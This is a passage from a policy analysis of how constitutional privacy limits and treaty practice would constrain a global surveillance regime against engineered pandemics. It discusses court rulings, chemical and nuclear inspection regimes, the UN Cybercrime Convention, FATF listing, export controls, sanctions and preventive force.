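In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court considered the case of Clarice Covert, who had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. A US military court had tried her without a jury under an agreement with Britain. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional, and four justices said that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's restraints. The president and Senate therefore could not make an unconstitutional search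 lawful by promising it to other states in a treaty.

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, would be the main obstacle to broad surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators looking into a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points, about a hundred a day. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the investigators had needed a warrant, even though a telephone company already held the data. Bostrom's freedom tag would record far more than this about everyone, including people not suspected of any crime.

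But the justices said that the police may still act without a warrant in emergencies such as bomb threats, and they expressly did not rule on data collection for foreign affairs or national security.

*City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) is closer to a search of the whole population. The police had set up roadblocks to look for drugs, stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, about 9 per cent of the total. The Supreme Court found the roadblocks unconstitutional because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. Ten years earlier it had approved roadblocks in Michigan to catch drunk drivers, who are an immediate danger to others on the road, although the police had arrested only two of 126 drivers. The purpose of the roadblocks evidently mattered more than the number of offenders caught.

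The justices added in *Edmond* that the Constitution would almost certainly allow a suitably designed roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. They did not need this remark to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts, but few judges would likely disagree. Police could probably stop every car if they knew that someone was driving through a city with an engineered virus, but they could hardly keep the roadblocks up for twenty years just because someone might make one.

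### Searching for people nobody suspects

The German Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar question about databases. After it emerged that several of the 11 September 2001 hijackers had studied in Hamburg, German police began looking for "sleepers", terrorists living quietly until they received orders. They searched records from universities, residents' registers and the register of foreigners for men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, Muslim, and linked by birth or nationality to certain countries. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the police collected about 5.2 million records and found some 11,000 matches. As far as anyone knows, the searches uncovered no sleepers.

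A Moroccan student challenged the search, and in April 2006 the court ruled in his favour. It held that the police may search this way only if there is a concrete danger to something as important as people's lives or state security. A danger is concrete if specific facts make harm sufficiently probable in the foreseeable future. A general threat like the one that had existed since 2001 was not enough. The police would have needed facts suggesting, for example, that someone in Germany was preparing an attack.

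This creates a difficulty for the police, because a dragnet is most useful for finding people they don't already know about. If they must first have evidence of a plot, they will often find the plotters by ordinary investigation or not at all. The court accepted this drawback. A society can perhaps tolerate missing some plots when an attack might kill 3,000 people, but its judges might decide otherwise if missing one could mean a billion deaths. The German test leaves some room for this, since the probability of harm it requires falls as the possible harm grows, but it still requires specific facts.

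### Surveillance before the danger exists

European and American judges have usually accepted very broad measures against a specific, present threat but resisted permanent measures against a possible one. Bostrom's proposal needs permanent measures if, as he suggests, the surveillance system must be ready before the dangerous technology is. A government would have to persuade a court to approve monitoring everyone because someone might one day discover such a technology. The case that the German court rejected in 2006 was much stronger, because al-Qaeda existed and had already killed thousands.

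Once the technology existed, the courts would probably be a smaller obstacle. A published recipe for a pandemic would be a serious, genuine and present threat by any definition, and it would not go away, so a European government could order general retention and renew the order for as long as necessary. Judges who have accepted France's declarations since 1994 would be unlikely to reject such orders.

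The pattern also has exceptions. American airports have screened every passenger since 1973, and courts accept this without evidence that anyone plans to attack a particular flight. In 2006 a federal appeals court approved random bag searches on the New York subway, although there was no specific threat to the city. The police had begun the searches after the London bombings, and passengers who objected could leave the station. EU states can also check everyone arriving from outside the EU, with no time limit.

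These permanent measures all apply to a particular place or activity that people can avoid or expect to involve some checks. Screening DNA orders is similar because it examines a purchase that few people ever make. Any of these courts would probably uphold it, even without evidence of a plot, so a government that refused to require it would have difficulty citing its courts as the reason.

Some courts might reject cameras in every home, whatever the danger. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the CJEU held that the directive had left the essence of the right to privacy intact because it did not give the authorities access to the content of communications. The freedom tag would record almost everything people said. In 2004 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that even someone suspected of a serious crime has an innermost sphere of private life that the state may not enter. Officers bugging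 a home must stop listening and delete the recording if they hear a conversation that belongs to this sphere. The court bases this on human dignity, which it does not weigh against other interests, however important. Germany's constitution also forbids any amendment that would weaken the guarantee of dignity, so parliament could not lawfully permit the cameras by amending it.

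## How treaties make room for constitutional limits

A government whose constitution forbids a measure can sometimes still join a treaty that calls for it. Negotiators have let such states limit what inspectors see, exempt certain sites, use a different method for the same purpose, or write the safeguards into their own law. Most of these compromises also make the treaty easier to evade, which matters more when a single evasion could do more harm.

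### A challenge inspection step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared plants. A party that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, declared or not, and the other party has no right to refuse. The timetable is in the treaty's verification annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

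1. The requesting state names the site, the rule it thinks the other state is breaking, and its evidence. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote, if it finds the request frivolous or abusive.
2. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. None of them may come from either of the two countries.
3. Within 24 hours of their arrival, the government must accept the requested perimeter or propose a wider one. It must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours later, the wider perimeter stands.
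4. Meanwhile, the government and then the inspectors record every vehicle that leaves. The inspectors may examine these vehicles, except for private cars, but they may not search people.
5. The government must let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after they landed. They have 84 hours to do their work, unless the government agrees to more.
6. Their report covers what they found and how much access they had.

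The government can therefore have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. A factory making nerve agent could hardly disappear in that time, and inspectors can test the soil and waste water around the site for traces. But someone could carry a few vials of virus out in a pocket.

Once the inspectors are inside, managed access lets the government protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals. It can also limit how many buildings the inspectors enter, though they choose which ones. If they may enter three of a site's ten buildings and have no clue where to look, they have a 70 per cent chance of missing a workshop hidden in one of the ten.

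The annex also requires a government to let inspectors see as much as it can, while allowing for "any constitutional obligations it may have" on property rights or searches and seizures. The government may not use this clause to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. For example, if a judge will not let inspectors into a locked storeroom, the government might offer them delivery records, staff interviews and samples from the drains.

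A state that limits inspections on constitutional grounds has to explain more than one that gives inspectors full access. This duty is weak because it only requires the state to make an effort. A government that tried everything its courts allowed and still could not show what was in a storeroom would have met its obligation. Other states would at least learn from the inspectors' report that the question was unresolved.

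### The American warrant

Before the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, American lawyers worried that inspections without a warrant would violate the Fourth Amendment. Congress addressed this in the law that carries out the convention, now part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The government first asks the site's owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can get an administrative warrant without suspecting the owner of wrongdoing. A judge must issue the warrant promptly once the government shows, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant and that the OPCW selected it properly.

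A challenge inspection without the owner's consent requires a criminal search warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause, meaning evidence that gives good reason to believe a crime has been or is being committed. President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, gave Congress a certification on this subject because the Senate had made protection against unreasonable searches a condition of joining. The warrant could be a serious obstacle. A foreign government whose only evidence came from a spy might give up the inspection rather than show that evidence to an American judge.

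Congress also added two limits that the Fourth Amendment does not require. Samples may not go to laboratories abroad, so other countries have to rely on analysis done in the United States. The president may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, whereas the convention lets a government protect its secrets only by managing inspectors' access. If every party claimed this power, challenge inspections would be voluntary.

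The convention forbids reservations to its main articles, but the U.S. Senate (1997) asserted a right to make them anyway. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate made none when it approved the treaty. It also declared that nothing in the convention requires the United States to do what its Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". After *Reid v. Covert*, American courts would have taken much the same view without the declaration. The quoted phrase is more of a problem for other states, because it lets the United States decide when its Constitution excuses it from complying.

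The Senate also told presidents to seek a challenge inspection urgently if they found persuasive evidence of a serious violation by another country. But no state is publicly known to have requested one in almost thirty years. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without requesting an inspection. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, American, British and French forces bombed three sites in the country. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. Inspectors still prepare for one, and member states have asked for regular reports on their readiness, such as the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

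Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing and so clear a guilty state, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return. Whatever the reason, nobody knows how the constitutional clause would work in a real dispute. The evidence for such compromises comes from thousands of routine inspections, many at private plants in countries with strong property rights.

The convention also obliges each party to apply its bans to private individuals, and American prosecutors once applied this ban broadly. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on a car door, a mailbox and a doorknob to hurt a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and prosecutors charged Bond under the law against chemical weapons.

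In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court ruled in Bond's favour. Six of them held that the federal chemical weapons law did not cover a local assault, because Congress had not clearly said it meant to take such cases from the states. They did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. The ruling is unlikely to protect someone who tried to start a pandemic, but it suggests that Congress would have to spell out any new power over what people do at home.

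### What nuclear inspectors have accepted

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material they declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to look for undeclared work. More than 140 states have such a protocol in force. Like the chemical convention, the protocol allows managed access.

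The United States brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2009, with an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance. The exclusion does little harm to other countries, because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and inspectors are not there to find out whether it does. In a country without nuclear weapons, the same exclusion would defeat the protocol's purpose, because the government would use it to keep inspectors away from any secret bomb programme.

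A monitoring requirement for biology would be closer to the second case. Military biodefence laboratories, such as the one the FBI linked to the anthrax letters of 2001, have the materials and skilled people an attacker needs. A state that exempted these laboratories on national security grounds could leave a larger gap than a state that kept cameras out of its citizens' homes.

Argentina and Brazil declined the standard terms and offered an alternative. Both had enrichment programmes, and both objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. In 1991 they set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. An agreement signed that December added IAEA inspections.

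Both countries later joined the treaty, but for decades they declined the Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed that a country seeking to buy sensitive technology could, for the time being, use a regional arrangement like theirs instead. Such arrangements are called equivalent safeguards, which are different measures that other states accept because they achieve the same protection.

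The arrangement is credible because the inspectors come from the neighbour with the most to fear from a secret bomb, and because the IAEA checks the same material. It also survived a dispute over secrecy in 2004, when Brazil refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying they contained trade secrets. The two sides agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and connections around the centrifuges, which was enough to track the uranium going in and out.

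But without an Additional Protocol, the protection is not quite the same. The IAEA can confirm that declared material is where it should be, but it does not conclude that the country has no undeclared material. That gap matters because a lone attacker would work at a hidden site. Nuclear inspectors also have some time, since they assume that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and aim to notice within a month if that much has gone missing. This approach would be harder to apply to a virus, which can be grown from an amount too small to see.

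### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024, is closer to a monitoring requirement because it obliges states to give their police surveillance powers. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, police must be able to order a company to preserve particular data for renewable periods of up to 90 days. They must also be able to search computers, obtain subscribers' details, record in real time who is communicating with whom and, for serious crimes, intercept the content of communications.

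All these powers are for specific criminal investigations, so the convention does not require any state to watch its whole population. A country whose courts struck down blanket data retention could still comply, since the preservation order is much like the "quick freeze" that Germany once proposed.

Under the convention, each state sets the conditions and safeguards for these powers in its own legislation. It may limit the real-time recording of traffic data to certain offences. If the principles of its legal system prevent officials from collecting the data themselves, it may use other measures, but these must ensure that the data is still collected in real time.

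Critics think the convention protects governments' powers much better than people's rights. Human Rights Watch (2024) objects that it requires broad electronic surveillance, even for crimes that have nothing to do with computers. The digital rights group EFF points out that most of the powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* adds three more detailed complaints:

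- States must help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, and each state decides which crimes those are.
- Companies and officials must keep the surveillance secret, and nobody has to tell the people affected, even afterwards.
- A state may help investigate something that is legal on its own territory, because it can insist that both countries treat the act as a crime but does not have to.

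Burrows (2025), a former member of the American negotiating team, argues in *In Defense of the UN Cybercrime Convention* that no earlier UN crime treaty had so many human rights protections. A state can refuse a request, he says, if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. The Budapest Convention, an older treaty that critics of the UN convention often prefer, allows states to share electronic evidence of any crime. Germany's justice ministry also relies on the grounds for refusal, according to heise online's *Surveillance worldwide*.

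The treaty text partly supports each side. It requires every party to respect proportionality and its existing human rights obligations, which critics sometimes understate. But a party has to provide judicial or other independent review only "as appropriate", and under its own law. Burrows is right that the safeguards also apply when a state uses the new powers to help another country. As Just Security warns, however, they may not apply to data a state already holds from blanket retention.

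Leaving the safeguards to national law therefore has a different drawback from managed access. It leaves the police just as effective but harms people in countries with weak courts, whose governments gain an international justification for surveillance without having to accept much control over it.

The convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications in early December, and needs 40 ratifications to take effect, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway and India signed between June and September 2026. The United States has not signed. In November 2024, American officials said they would not ratify until other countries had put adequate human rights controls in place (Nextgov's *US still backs UN cyber pact* (2024)). After the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, the State Department told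 The Record only that it "continues to review the treaty".

The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* reproduces the reservations of the three countries that have ratified the convention: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Qatar rejects three articles, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflict with Islamic law, its legislation and its values. Vietnam will apply the convention in accordance with its "constitutional principles", a phrase that a liberal democracy might use to protect privacy. All three countries refuse to let other parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice, so no court can easily decide whether their exceptions are justified.

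Burrows expects a conference of the parties to supervise the convention and criticise abuses. But Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments have not agreed on the conference's rules, partly because they disagree about the role of independent groups. Russia and China already want a supplementary protocol with many more offences, and Russia's draft adds electronic surveillance and undercover operations online. The EU, Britain and Norway first want evidence of a gap in the convention. A state could decline to join the protocol, but if it accepted the convention because the terms suited its constitution, it may soon face pressure to accept more.

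### What the licensing democracy could offer

Suppose that most states have adopted a monitoring requirement. The licensing democracy, whose constitution bans bulk monitoring, asks an international body to accept compulsory synthesis screening, laboratory licences, and searches with a warrant instead. The chemical convention suggests that the body should ask how the democracy will address each concern that bulk monitoring would have covered. The example of Argentina and Brazil suggests that the body should not rely on the government's own account of the results.

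| Measure | Evidence the body could ask for | Whom it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory synthesis screening | Results of disguised orders to every supplier, and a count of DNA-printing machines | Anyone who can get or make the material without an order |
| Laboratory licensing | Unannounced visits, stock checks, and no exemption for military laboratories | A trusted insider, or someone working in an unlicensed room |
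| Searches with a warrant | Time from alarm to search, measured in drills | Anyone who gives nobody a reason for suspicion |

Another democracy with a similar constitution could supply the inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil do for each other. These inspectors would understand the legal limits, and their own country would suffer if they missed something. They should be able to choose which suppliers and laboratories to test, because the host government might otherwise show them only the best ones.

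The number of disguised orders needed depends on the technology. For the harder technology in the earlier calculation, where one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, every state would have to stop 98.8 per cent of attackers to hold the world's total risk to 1 per cent over fifty years. If testers placed about 250 randomly chosen orders and suppliers caught them all, the body could be 95 per cent confident that screening was at least that reliable. This would take less than three weeks at a hundred orders a week. But the testers should repeat the exercise at each supplier, because attackers look for the worst one.

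For the easy technology, where every attempt succeeds, the standard is 99.99988 per cent. Reaching the same confidence would require about 2.5 million test orders without a miss, which would take more than 450 years at the same pace.

The main thing to check about the warrants is how quickly they can be issued. The chemical convention allows five days, which is far too long when a suspect can empty a freezer in an hour. The democracy could keep a judge on duty at all times and let the police enter at once in an emergency. Its law could also allow a warrant based solely on an unlicensed person's order for part of a dangerous virus. If another country sent a warning about a suspect, the judge would need to be able to see the evidence in private, because governments with secret sources might otherwise withhold the warning.

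Suppose the three measures together stop 95 per cent of attackers. With the harder technology, a democracy of 10 million people would add a risk of about one in 20,000 over fifty years. This is four times its share, by population, of the world's 1 per cent allowance, but small enough for the body to accept. If countries with a combined population of a billion claimed the same terms, they would use up half of that allowance. The body would have to limit how many people could live under such exceptions, or expect better results from the states that wanted one. It would also need proof that the democracy vetted foreigners who came to work in its laboratories.

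Acceptance should also have an end date. The body could approve the measures for two years at a time, and review them sooner if a laboratory trial showed that novices no longer needed ordered DNA or professional equipment. A government that knew these terms in advance could decide on its next step while it still had time to hold a referendum.

### When no exception would be safe

The exception becomes dangerous well before the technology is easy to use. If the measures stop 95 per cent of attackers, this one democracy would use up the 1 per cent risk allowed for the whole world once one in fifty of the remaining attackers succeeded. If all of them succeeded, the chance of a catastrophe starting there within fifty years would be about 39 per cent. The risk would probably be even higher, because the measures are unlikely to work as well against a technology that easy to use.

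Better drafting could not help at that point, because a promise to make every reasonable effort is not enough if one failure kills billions of people, and a judge cannot issue a warrant for someone nobody suspects. The democracy would have to change its constitution, if it lawfully could, or stay outside the system.

The body could then fairly refuse any exception only if the states that had accepted full monitoring carried it out almost perfectly. If their systems were only 99.9 per cent reliable, a catastrophe would still be almost certain, and the democracy's citizens would have given up their privacy for almost no gain in safety.

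## Enforcement against a state that refuses

Suppose the international body rejects the licensing democracy's request for an exception, and the democracy still refuses to monitor its people. Other states can criticise it publicly, restrict trade with it, ask the UN Security Council for sanctions or, at the extreme, attack it. The same tools would also have to work on a poor state that would comply if it had the money and staff, and on a great power that is hard to hurt.

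### Peer review and listing

Banking is the best example of governments adopting intrusive monitoring largely without a treaty. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set standards against money laundering, and it later added terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations. Banks follow these by identifying their customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions to the authorities, so private companies now monitor almost everyone who has a bank account.

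FATF puts pressure on governments in several steps:

1. Officials from other countries carry out a "mutual evaluation". They rate the country's laws against each recommendation and judge how well its system works in practice.
2. A country that does badly usually has a year to correct the problems.
3. If serious problems remain, FATF puts the country on its "grey list", and the government promises to complete an action plan by certain deadlines.
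4. Once the government has done most of what it promised, a team visits to check that the reforms are real and likely to last.
5. A country that does not cooperate can end up on the "blacklist". FATF then asks all other countries to apply extra checks to its transactions or to take countermeasures.

FATF's *grey list* (2026) included 22 countries and territories in June. One was Monaco, which had promised two years earlier to seize more criminal property and punish breaches more severely. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that Monaco left the list in October, along with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Iran, North Korea and Burma stayed on the blacklist. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) adds that FATF warned Vietnam about its slow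 progress.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, and its standards do not call for banks to cut off whole classes of customers. Some banks do so anyway, because customers in these countries bring more paperwork and more trouble with the bank's own regulator. Investors may also take the list as a warning.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated how grey-listing affected capital inflows in 89 mostly emerging economies between 2000 and 2017. It used machine learning to select controls from the many other things that affect capital flows, such as American interest rates and a country's own growth. It found that grey-listing cut inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Because the paper compared quarterly flows with quarterly GDP, a country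 that produces $100 billion a year would lose about $1.9 billion in a quarter.

That figure may be too high. Several earlier studies found small effects or none, and *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. The paper also reports a sudden drop at the date of listing, which is good evidence that the listing itself causes some of the loss, since a country's laws do not get worse overnight. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost.

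The threat of such losses can lead a state to change its laws. Pakistan told the Security Council in 2004 that the Council could not legislate for the world. FATF put Pakistan on its grey list in June 2018. Pakistan's parliament passed more than a dozen laws on money laundering and terrorist financing in 2020 alone, and FATF removed the country from the list in October 2022 after it had completed 34 tasks.

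It is less clear that the laws achieve much. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still had serious trouble making them work. Lagarda and Verastegui warn that their results show pressure on governments and banks, not a reduction in money laundering. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A government under similar pressure to prevent catastrophic misuse could buy cameras and write procedures without following up any alarms. FATF has tried to address superficial compliance by giving more weight to results in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025.

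Governments can also use the standards against their critics. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law whose title refers to financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Much of it concerned charities and other associations, and it let the interior minister suspend staff charged with terrorism offences. Amnesty International (2021) accused the government in *Weaponizing Counterterrorism* of using FATF's requirements as a pretext to restrict civil society. FATF still grey-listed Turkey in 2021. In its current action plans, FATF tells several countries, including Kenya and Lebanon, to monitor non-profit organisations without disrupting their legitimate work.

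Canada is a democracy whose constitution stopped it from fully applying FATF's recommendations. These cover lawyers who handle clients' money, but in 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the government could not make lawyers collect information about their clients and then let officials search the lawyers' offices for it. In 2016, FATF's evaluators called the gap a significant loophole. Canada's law societies have their own rules on cash and on identifying clients, a kind of equivalent safeguard, and Canada was not on the grey list in June 2026. Peer review seems to have allowed a principled refusal, though it helped that the refusal covered only one profession and that Canada is a founding member of FATF.

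Using FATF's methods against the licensing democracy might not hurt it much. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging economies, and investors are unlikely to leave a rich country with reliable courts because it lacks cameras in homes. A biosecurity list might work better if it made foreign drug companies and universities reluctant to work with the country's laboratories. The democracy would then have a reason to improve its laboratory controls, which it can lawfully do.

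Poor states may be willing to comply but lack the capacity. Haiti made commitments to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in June 2021 and has missed every deadline, though FATF acknowledges that it has made progress during a severe security crisis. Cameroon's deadlines have also all passed. Losing foreign capital does not help either government train investigators. FATF (2024) changed its gray-list criteria to focus on its own members, high-income countries and larger financial sectors, and mostly to spare the least developed countries. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, told moneylaundering.com that international financial centres should also face higher standards (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024).

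Great powers face little risk of being listed. FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying companies' real owners. Congress then passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF has never grey-listed the United States. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but by October 2026 it had not blacklisted Russia. FATF decides by consensus, so a few friendly members can block the listing of a powerful country.

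### Conditional access

States can also reserve something valuable for countries that accept monitoring. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, and in return they can buy reactors and fuel for peaceful use. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally sold nuclear technology only to countries that let inspectors check all their nuclear material.

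Nearly every state has accepted this bargain, but India never did. It went without most nuclear imports for decades and built reactors and bombs on its own. In 2008 the United States persuaded the other suppliers to make an exception for India, which opened its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons. India was a large market and a useful partner against China. A state that other countries need can therefore refuse and hold out for better terms.

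The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent because it combined a penalty with financial help. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. From 1990, a fund paid for by richer members also covered developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. Similar funding would particularly suit poor states. Bostrom estimates that universal monitoring would cost $140 per person a year, which is 14 per cent of GDP in a country with an income of $1,000 a head. Other countries will have to pay for the system if they want such a country to have one.

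For AI, chips are the obvious thing to withhold, and their supply is currently easy to control. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Unlike the nuclear bargain, these controls are meant to preserve an American advantage, and Washington has not offered to lift them in return for safeguards against misuse. But in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell China its H200 chip, a fairly powerful model, provided the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Lewis argues that unilateral export controls cannot replace an agreement. If a country cannot earn access by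 behaving better, export controls may slow it down but give it no reason to cooperate.

Withholding chips would also do little to stop a lone attacker who runs an existing open-weight model. Restrictions on biotechnology would address the danger more directly. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of more than 40 governments, coordinates export licences for dangerous pathogens and some laboratory equipment, including certain machines for making DNA. Its members could agree to export these machines only if they have the kind of screening lock that the new American policy requires. Machines exported to the refusing state would then have the safeguard built in, even if that state passed no law requiring it.

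This would not work on China, which has about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA and does not belong to the group. It could work well on the licensing democracy if other states ask for something its government can lawfully give. The threat of losing access might persuade a parliament to require DNA screening, but it cannot make a court approve cameras in homes, and in Germany even a constitutional amendment might not be enough to allow them.

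Exporters would have to be selective about what they withheld from a state that refuses safeguards. A broad ban on biotechnology could make everyone less safe, because a country without modern diagnostic equipment or vaccines would be slower to notice and contain an outbreak.

### Security Council sanctions

The Security Council can make such restrictions legally binding on every state. North Korea is the hardest test of what binding restrictions achieve. After its first nuclear test in October 2006, the Council banned trade with it in major weapons and luxury goods. North Korea had carried out six tests by the end of 2017, and the Council had also banned the country's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped its refined oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years.

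Sanctions did severe economic damage. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korean exports fell by 86 per cent in 2018, to about $240 million. But North Korea kept its weapons, and outside experts now estimate that it has around 50 warheads. It has also found income that sanctions do not block. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, roughly six times its 2018 export earnings.

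Other powers then stopped cooperating. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. In March 2024 Russia, by then buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported on sanctions violations. Eleven governments have since set up their own monitoring team, without UN authority. Legal disapproval has had little effect either. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

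The licensing democracy would be much easier to pressure, because its voters would feel the losses and could remove the government. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) judged in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that about a third of the sanctions they studied since the First World War were at least partly successful, and that sanctions worked better against friends than against enemies. Critics think the estimated success rate is far too high, because some of the governments that gave way were also facing military force. But the finding about friends and enemies is plausible, because a friendly country usually has more trade to lose.

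Sanctions could also backfire on the states that impose them. Suppose again that the democracy's own measures stop 95 per cent of attackers. If its voters elected a party that ended those measures in protest at the sanctions, and nothing replaced them, the country would let through twenty times as many attackers. Exempting medicines, laboratory safety equipment and exchanges between police forces from the sanctions would reduce this danger, but not remove voters' resentment.

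Sanctions make little sense against a poor state that cannot comply, because they take away money it needs to do so. The Security Council cannot impose them on a permanent member without that member's consent.

### Force without a plot

International law allows a state to use force with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments add that a state attacked by a terrorist group may strike that group in another country if that country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. The United States used this argument in 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Many other states have never accepted the doctrine, partly because the state using force decides whether the other government has done enough.

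Even governments that accept the doctrine would find it hard to apply here. It requires an actual or imminent attack by a specific attacker, and the licensing democracy may contain no plotter. If foreign intelligence identified one, the democracy's police would be willing and able to make an arrest. The doctrine fits a country that shelters a known attacker or has lost control of the territory where the attacker works, but not one that declines to search everybody.

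In *A Duty to Prevent* (2004), Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter went further than existing law by proposing that states have a collective duty to stop dangerous governments from acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction, by force if all else fails, and preferably through the Security Council or a regional organisation. But they meant governments whose rulers face no internal checks on their power. A democracy that refuses surveillance because its judges enforce the constitution is almost the opposite case, and a dictatorship that monitors every home would fit their description much better.

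In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) propose rules meant to limit the abuse of force against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. An attack on the refusing state would be force of this kind. Governments that want to attack must first present their evidence and aims to the Security Council. After the attack, an impartial commission investigates whether the evidence was sound and the force proportionate. Governments found to have been wrong face penalties, such as paying compensation, and governments that blocked a justified attack can also be held responsible. If the Council does not act, a coalition of democracies could authorise the attack under similar rules.

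The scheme would make a government more careful about exaggerating its evidence, but the penalty would be hard to collect from a country strong enough to have started a war. The commission would also have trouble reaching a verdict about the refusing state. Investigators in Iraq could look for weapons and report that there were none, but in the democracy they would only confirm the lack of surveillance that was already known. They could hardly establish whether one of its citizens would have started a pandemic thirty years later.

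An American strike on Sudan shows how badly a government can misjudge even a specific accusation. On 20 August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. American officials said that a soil sample from near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. The factory had supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines, and no good evidence has emerged that it made anything else.

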